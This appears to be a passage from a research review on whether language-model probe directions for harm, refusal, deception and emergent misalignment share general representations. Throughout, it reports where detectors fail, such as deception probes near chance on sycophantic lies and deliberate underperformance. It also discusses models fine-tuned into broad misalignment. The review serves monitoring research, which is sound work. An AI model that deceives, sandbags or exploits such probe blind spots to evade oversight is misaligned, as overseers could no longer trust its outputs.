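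The labels describe what a sentence does rather than a type of harm such as fraud or violence, and advice on avoiding detection can appear in a trace about either. The ten harmful behaviours still share a parent category, and Kakkar and colleagues found that the directions for some of them were nearly perpendicular. In QwQ-32B, the directions for technical details and avoiding detection were perpendicular throughout the network. The researchers conclude that the model distinguishes how it is being harmful as well as whether it is.

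They found each behaviour's direction by contrasting it with all the other behaviours, most of which are also harmful. This removes much of what the harmful behaviours have in common. Suppose all 16 behaviours are equally frequent and each one's vector has its own part of length 1, while the ten harmful ones also share a part of length 1, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. Two harmful behaviours then have a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting the average of the other 15 behaviours, nine of which are harmful, removes 60% of the shared part and lowers the cosine to 0.07.

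The published curves come from a nonlinear method instead of a difference in means, but that method contrasts the same examples, so it probably has a similar bias. The near-perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence against a general harm direction, and the near-parallel ones from the Alpaca comparison are weak evidence for one.

Linear probes had an F1 score above 0.85 at separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but only 0.46 to 0.50 with all 16 labels. Scores on coarser labels would rise even without a hierarchy, because merging two labels turns any confusion between them into a correct answer. Merging the labels into random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain is due to the actual grouping.

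### Harm directions before training

An untrained network has no concept of harm, so any structure in its activations must come from the texts or the method. In 2026, researchers tracked harm directions across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. They used 1,000 training prompts for each of seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations for a category's prompts and for Alpaca prompts.

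These directions already separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts very well at the start of training. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary. In early checkpoints, the AUC for some categories fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, while the AUC for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained network. A random network can separate the prompts by their words alone, so a high AUC in the finished model isn't enough to show that it represents harm.

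A more demanding test paired harmful prompts with versions that replaced the harmful content but kept the structure. On this test, the untrained network scored close to chance, and the AUC rose during training. This is the study's best evidence that OLMo learns something about harm. When the harmless versions were also paraphrased, scores were again high early in training, so differences in sentence structure can also distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

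The seven directions did not merge into one. Drug abuse, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence stayed fairly close together throughout training, privacy was the furthest from the rest, and hate speech and discrimination were in between. Part of this arrangement already existed in the untrained network, which suggests that this part reflects the wording of the prompts. *HarmProfile* (2026) found a similar pattern in embeddings of harmful texts that models had written. Privacy and hate formed tight, separate clusters, while fraud and illicit activity were more spread out and partly overlapped. Since those embeddings represent finished texts, privacy may be an outlier because of how people and models write about it.

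The researchers also compared each category's direction with a "general harm" direction, computed from a balanced mixture of all seven categories. Some similarity is inevitable because the general direction is roughly the average of the seven. Even seven perpendicular directions of equal length would each have a cosine of 0.38 with their average. Leaving a category out of the mixture before comparing it would avoid this overlap, though both directions would still share the Alpaca baseline.

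### Harmful intent in twelve models

Llorente-Saguer looked for one direction that detects harmful requests in general. The main experiment covered 12 Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, including base models, instruction-tuned models, and versions with the refusal direction removed. For each model, 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts were enough to find a direction with an average AUC of 0.982.

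The direction also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones when the harmful prompts came from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two datasets not used to fit it. The AUC was about 0.96 with harmless prompts from Alpaca and 0.975 to 0.979 with those from XSTest, which superficially resemble harmful prompts. A direction that captured only difference from Alpaca should have given XSTest prompts high scores too. This result is therefore better evidence of a general harm direction than the similarity of the 55 probes, although other differences between the datasets could still help the direction separate them.

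*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports less success with harmless prompts of this kind. Its probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, and a decision threshold chosen on one dataset did not work on another. A probe with a high AUC can still have these problems, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, while deciding whether a "harmful" probe covers phishing requires one.

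With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, Llorente-Saguer's directions caught 80% of harmful prompts on average. The results are broken down by dataset, not by kind of harm, so the directions might miss a fifth of every kind, or they might catch nearly all violent requests and miss most requests for fraud. A company that relies on them to detect fraud would need to know how many fraud requests they miss.

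Like Shah and colleagues, Llorente-Saguer removed a direction and fitted a new one. The AUC fell to an average of 0.598 across four instruction-tuned models, which seems to contradict the 87% accuracy of the retrained probes. Llorente-Saguer takes the drop as a sign that the harm signal is concentrated in one direction. However, Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means, $\delta$. This gives the two classes exactly the same average in the fitting data, so no linear score can have a higher average for one class than for the other there. Much of the drop would therefore occur for any concept, however many directions the model used for it. Shah and colleagues removed a trained probe's weight vector, which generally leaves part of $\delta$ in place for the next probe to use.

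The direction also depends on how the researcher summarises a prompt's activations. Llorente-Saguer compared taking the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens with reading only the last token after the instruction. The two methods gave directions about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.3), but each still separated the prompts well, with an AUC of at least 0.91, on activations summarised the other way. Researchers comparing a "phishing" direction with a "harmful" one should therefore extract both in the same way and check which prompts each one flags, as well as the angle between them.

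### Self-harm posts

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, studied one harm category, self-harm, in four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained probes to separate social media posts about self-harm from control posts, using 400 posts from one dataset and 600 from another. The best probes had AUCs of 0.70 to 0.82 on the first dataset and 0.92 to 0.97 on the second. AUCs differed more between datasets than between models, probably because the first dataset contains more figurative language.

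A topic-matched test would have to include the kinds of posts the probes misclassified. Many false alarms on the first dataset were posts that promoted mental health awareness or described someone else's crisis. The missed posts often used metaphors or referred to popular culture. A probe that had mostly learned the topic of self-harm would make the same kinds of mistakes.

The self-harm direction changed considerably across layers. Directions in neighbouring layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but the average between the first and last thirds of a network was only 0.14 to 0.38. A researcher who compares a "harmful" direction from an early layer with a "self-harm" direction from a late one could therefore find them almost unrelated for reasons that have nothing to do with subsumption.

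The probe on Gemma 3 4B had the highest AUC on the first dataset, but its two groups were the least separated along the difference in means, at 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.95 to 1.26 for the other models. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the signal over many dimensions, so a test based only on the difference in means could miss part of it.

They did not compare self-harm with a general harm direction or with other harms. The first dataset also labels posts about drugs, sex and conflict, which could have served as sibling examples, but the control set excluded them. It is also unclear whether self-harm posts belong under "harmful request". Someone who writes about feeling suicidal may be asking for help, and a monitor would be wrong to treat that post like a request for a weapon.

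### Removing weights for one kind of harm

Similar directions don't show that a model uses the same mechanism for different harms. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, tested for a shared mechanism more directly by changing the model's weights. They estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of a harmful response, then removed the weights with the largest estimated effects, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, with little loss of general ability apart from some decline in following instructions.

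They also chose weights using one kind of harm and tested the effect of changing them on another. When testing malware weights on privacy violations, for example, they left out prompts about malware that steals personal data because these belong to both categories. Changing the weights chosen from malware prompts also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and most other pairs of categories gave similar results. The weights chosen for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially, while those for a harmful category and for trivia questions hardly overlapped.

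This shows that different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights, but not that a "harmful" probe will recognise every kind of harmful request. The altered models could still recognise such requests and explain why they were dangerous, so recognition must depend at least partly on other weights. They also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, which means the shared weights affect some topics close to harm too.

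### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers can give each category its own harmless examples on the same topic, such as questions about how to recognise phishing emails, to make sure that a common direction isn't just "unlike Alpaca". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses a harm direction of this kind, found by subtracting harmless "request twins" from harmful ones. In GPT-OSS, harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart on this measure. The OLMo results are a reason to check the wording of such pairs, for example by repeating the test on an untrained network.

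With matched examples, nearly parallel directions would be good evidence for a common parent. The topic of phishing would appear in both the harmful and harmless examples and mostly cancel out, leaving what makes the request harmful. The model could then represent harmful phishing requests as the intersection of "about phishing" and "harmful", which lies inside "harmful" whatever the angle between the two directions.

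A second test leaves one category out of training. A researcher could train a "harmful" probe on ten of CatQA's parent categories and test it on the eleventh, after removing questions that also fit the other ten, as Orgad and colleagues did. Testing on a new dataset, as Llorente-Saguer did, is a weaker test of whether the probe recognizes new kinds of harm, since the training and test datasets may contain requests about the same crimes.

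Training a classifier to separate sibling concepts tests whether those concepts have distinct parts. For example, a probe could learn to separate fraud requests from violent ones, with no harmless examples. Since neither group comes from Alpaca, the probe can't use differences from Alpaca to tell them apart. If this probe fails while the "harmful" probe works, the model may represent harm without distinguishing the two kinds.

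The most direct test of subsumption is the violation rate, the share of the child probe's correct detections on which the parent probe does not fire. Suppose a phishing probe fires on 90 of 100 phishing requests, and a "harmful" probe trained without any fraud examples fires on 72 of those 90 (80% coverage). The violation rate is 18/90, or 20%. If the "harmful" probe also fires on 70 of 90 harmless questions about phishing, it mostly responds to the topic, and the 80% coverage is not evidence that it detects harm.

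The studies ran these tests to the following extent:

| Study | Harmless examples matched by topic | Harm category left out | Classifiers between siblings | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| OLMo 3 checkpoints | In some tests | Partly, by testing each category's direction on mixed harms | No | No |
| Llorente-Saguer | Partly, with XSTest | No, only new datasets | No | No |
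| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | No | No | No | No |
| Kakkar and colleagues | Roughly, with sentences from the same traces | No | Yes, between behaviours | No |
| Orgad and colleagues | No | Yes, for weights | No | No |

None of them measured how often a child probe fires when its parent probe does not, although this would need little new data. CatQA already sorts its questions by kind of harm, so researchers with a trained "harmful" probe could run it on each subcategory and report the violation rates, along with the false-alarm rate on harmless questions about the same topic.

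## Whether kinds of refusal, deception and misalignment share a general representation

Refusal, deception and misalignment are things the model does, whereas harm categories describe what a user asks for. Developers would like one detector for each of these behaviours too. A deception detector, for example, should work whether the model invents a fact, leaves one out or agrees with a user's mistake. Studies of whether this is possible have mostly measured overlap or transfer, which are not the same as subsumption.

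### Overlap, transfer and subsumption

Overlap is how similar the representations of two concepts are, measured for example by the cosine between their directions. Transfer is how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on another. Subsumption is stricter, because a detector for the parent concept must fire on every example of the child concept.

A probe can transfer very well and still miss a child completely. Suppose ten kinds of lie are equally common, and a "deception" probe separates nine of them perfectly from honest answers but only guesses on the tenth. Its overall AUC is the average over the ten kinds:

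$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 0.5}{10} = 0.95.$$

With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, this probe would catch about 1% of the tenth kind.

Poor transfer between sibling concepts doesn't disprove a hierarchy either. A probe trained on white lies may learn only what is specific to white lies, because that is enough to separate them from honest answers. It will then miss lies of omission even if the model represents what the two have in common.

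### Reasons for refusing

A model may refuse because a request is harmful, because it lacks the ability, or because the request is too vague. If the model represents these as kinds of a general concept, "refusing", their directions should share a component, and refusals for similar reasons should have more in common than refusals for dissimilar ones. A detector built from some kinds of refusal should also detect the others.

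In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found evidence that a single direction determines whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. Their finding concerned only one reason for refusing, so it did not show that all refusals share a direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, then found that even this one reason involves more than one direction. They searched for directions by optimisation in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and found whole cones of them:

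$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero}\}.$$

The vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular, and every direction in the cone affects whether the model refuses. Two perpendicular directions can therefore control the same behaviour, so a cosine near 0 between two refusal directions does not prove that they represent different concepts.

Perpendicular directions can also depend on each other, because later layers may combine them so that a change along one alters how strongly the other appears. Wollschläger and colleagues call two directions representationally independent if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected throughout the network. They found several refusal directions that meet this standard, which is evidence of separate mechanisms. But the cone is not a hierarchy, because nothing links any of these directions to a particular reason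 for refusing.

Judging a request harmful is also different from refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers after the instruction. Harmful requests that the model accepted were close to other harmful requests at the first position, but close to other accepted requests at the second.

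The researchers then asked the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no. Models also refuse some harmless requests and accept some harmful ones, so neither "harmful request" nor "refused request" contains the other. A refusal direction is therefore a poor substitute for a harmfulness direction when detecting harmful requests. On harmful prompts that got Qwen2 to comply through persuasion, a detector based on the model's harmfulness representation was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

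### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing a hierarchy of refusals. They computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B for each of 11 sets of prompts, using the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. Some sets concern hate speech or crime, while others contain prompts that ask for things the model cannot do, treat it as a person, or leave out necessary information. One set consists of harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses.

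The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities or information. Averaging the published cosines gives:

| Pairs of directions | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the safety cluster | 21 | 0.71 |
| Both in the ability and information cluster | 6 | 0.64 |
| One in each cluster | 28 | 0.42 |

The refusal vectors for hate speech and crime had a cosine of 0.92, while those for the core safety set and the set that treats the model as a person had a cosine of 0.23. A two-level hierarchy would produce this pattern. If each vector were a sum of perpendicular parts, about 42% of its squared length would be common to all refusals, roughly another quarter would be common to its cluster, and the rest would be specific to that vector.

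Some of that pattern probably comes from the data. Ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, which can make unrelated directions look alike, as with the harm probes. All four sets of prompts behind the ability and information cluster come from one dataset, CoCoNot, which also supplied one of the safety sets. The direction from that safety set has an average cosine of 0.64 with the directions from the other four CoCoNot sets, about the same as those four have with each other. The six safety directions from other sources average only 0.38 with those four. Joad and colleagues correctly point out that the CoCoNot safety set still belongs to the safety cluster, but these figures suggest that taking prompts from the same dataset makes directions more similar.

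Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made Gemma refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. Their effects differed more at lower strengths. At one moderate setting, the ability and information directions made Gemma refuse 38 to 40% of harmless prompts, compared with 56 to 82% for the safety directions. The reasons Gemma gave also depended on the direction. The direction for prompts that treat the model as a person led it to emphasise that it is not human, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

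The researchers also ranked SAE features by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on answered ones. At layer 20, any two of the 11 sets shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features. This overlap may overstate what the refusals have in common. Only a small fraction of an SAE's 16,384 features are active on any one prompt, so many of the 1,000 may never have fired on either group. These would all score zero, and a program that always breaks ties in the same order would list the same ones every time. Repeating the ranking on random groups of prompts would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

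### Harmful requests and questions about the model itself

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. One set of prompts were requests for help with things such as weapons, and the other were requests for the model's own instructions. For each set, they trained a classifier to separate it from ordinary factual questions, with ten prompts per group.

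The two classifier directions had a cosine of 0.25 with each other. Their cosines with a single refusal direction, computed as in the 2024 work, were 0.68 for harmful requests and 0.24 for questions about the model. These last two figures aren't a fair comparison, because the single direction is the difference in means between the same harmful requests and factual questions that the harmful-request classifier was trained to separate. A direction computed from both kinds of refusal would be a better candidate for the parent.

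A third classifier, trained to separate the two kinds of refusal directly without any factual questions, classified every held-out prompt correctly. Its average score was +81 for harmful requests, −78 for questions about the model, and roughly +3 for factual questions. Comparing both kinds with the same factual questions therefore can't be the only reason they look distinct, though it could still have raised the cosine of 0.25.

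The direct classifier can't show whether the two kinds of refusal have a common parent. Suppose harmful requests are at $p+h$, questions about the model are at $p+s$, and factual questions are at 0, where $p$ is what all refusals share. The difference between the two kinds is $h-s$, so $p$ cancels. If $h$ and $s$ are equally long and perpendicular to $p$ and to each other, factual questions fall halfway between the two kinds along $h-s$, as they did in Gemma. This would happen even if the two kinds of refusal shared nothing and $p$ were zero.

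The classifier might also be separating topics, since drugs and system prompts are different subjects whether or not the model refuses. Training it on harmless chemistry questions and answerable questions about AI models would show how well topic alone separates the two groups.

### Deception probes that miss some kinds of deception

The deception studies measured transfer directly. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) started with a common method in which the model reads the same factual sentence after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and a probe learns to tell the two cases apart. They tested such probes on ten datasets of answers that Gemma 2 9B had written itself.

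The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. The researchers also trained probes with instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Since they chose it by its score on that same dataset, some of the gain is luck. The differences between datasets were large:

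| Dataset | Standard probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Game in which the model is told to lie convincingly | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, which means the probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Yet probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, which must include at least two of the bottom three in the table. For those two, deceptive and honest answers are clearly distinguishable in the model's activations, but the "deception" probe mostly fails to separate them. Here a detector for the parent concept fails on child concepts that their own probes detect, although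 the probes trained on each dataset may owe some of their success to quirks of that dataset.

### General and specific truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But on two other datasets, these probes had an AUC of about 0.55, close to chance.

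One of these datasets consists of sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, and its true statements are counted as lies because they violate the user's expectations. It is debatable whether those true statements are lies, so the probe's failure on them may be a problem with the reference hierarchy. Sycophantic lies are a more convincing example of a child concept that the general probe misses.

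A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, and that training on a single type usually fails to find the general ones. But a general direction in this sense need not represent a parent concept. Suppose two kinds of lie are represented along perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. A probe along $u_1$ is useless for the second kind, but a probe along $u_1+u_2$ detects both, even though they have nothing in common. Testing on a kind left out of training, as suggested for harm probes, would distinguish a real parent from such a sum. The transfer among the five types provides this kind of evidence, unlike the success of the joint probe.

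The steering results also fit the idea that the general direction is a sum of specific ones. On factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B, steering with specific directions increased the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering with the general direction reduced them by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds by 1.05 and 0.93, and a test with only factual questions favours directions learned from facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may combine specific directions, which are the ones that actually affect the model's answers.

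Their study also explains why ordinary cosines can mislead. They compared two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ by

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second, with no correlation between them. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. The corrected value is 0.995, because the second coordinate hardly varies and both probes give nearly the same scores.

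This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good detector will usually be a good detector too. Like cosine, the measure is symmetric, so it cannot show which concept is the parent.

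Further training can change how kinds of lying relate to each other. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

Some of the missed cases may come from treating lying and deception as the same concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some "deception" probes are effectively lie detectors because of their training data. Lying is only a subtype of deception, since a model can also deceive by omission without saying anything false, so a lie detector shouldn't be expected to catch all deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) examines invention and omission as separate types, and reports that success at detecting deception doesn't always go with success at controlling it.

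### Models trained on different narrow harms

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Subsumption alone doesn't predict this. Giving harmful medical advice is a kind of misaligned behaviour, so a model that does it is misaligned, but it doesn't follow that the model will also recommend crimes. A shared representation of misalignment could explain why training on one kind of misaligned behaviour leads to others. If that explanation is right, models trained on different narrow harms should change along a similar direction.

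Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a common misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8 between models trained on different data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this similarity depends on the data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for harmful medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model increased them to 15.3%, the opposite of what we would expect if the two models shared a misalignment direction.

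The format of the training data seems to matter more than the kind of harm. In Qwen2.5 32B, the direction for harmful medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a model trained to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Its cosine with the direction from a model trained on the same medical data rewritten as code was only 0.46. If the common direction represented harm, we would expect the two medical models to be more alike. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found large effects from superficial features. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once.

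Nadaf (2026) argues in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the shared representation exists before the fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5 14B on the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. In each of four domains, including code, four directions captured the main differences. The four domains' sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

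Random sets are a weak baseline, because any description of the speaker may have a similar effect in every domain. Descriptions of the speaker as formal or casual gave an even higher overlap of 0.801, so high overlap between domains isn't specific to misalignment. Most of the reckless–cautious core still lies outside the core for style, so the two are distinct.

Nadaf also found that models trained separately on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 by chance. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that directions were similar for advice and different for code. In Nadaf's runs, training on insecure code didn't produce more misaligned answers than training on the same code presented as teaching material.

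The same limit applies to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), which looked for shared attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 heads in each by how far each head pushed activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models, whereas five heads picked at random from each model would have 0.001 in common on average.

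Restoring the original outputs of each model's five heads reduced misaligned answers from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Restoring random sets of heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and all three models learned from advice, so the heads may be specific to bad advice rather than to misalignment in general.

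### Learning the narrow behaviour alone

If the general and narrow behaviours have separate representations, a model should be able to learn one without the other. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that general misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment. In Nadaf's experiment, removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Either the narrow behaviour depends on the general representation, or the intervention removed something both behaviours depend on.

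Orgad and colleagues removed selected weights from a model before fine-tuning it. Removing weights chosen using a model misaligned in one domain also reduced misalignment after fine-tuning on another, which suggests a shared mechanism. They counted misaligned answers only outside the training domain, so the reduction doesn't show whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour it was trained on.

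There may also be no clear boundary between narrow and general misalignment. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. The further away it was, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and datasets. This is consistent with the model generalising by similarity, whereas a model that had simply switched on "misaligned" should misbehave about equally at every distance.

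An overall misalignment rate can hide a kind of misalignment that the general direction misses, just as an overall AUC can hide a kind of lie. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one. Researchers could use such a benchmark to check, for each behaviour, how often the model misbehaves and a detector built from the other seven fails to flag it.
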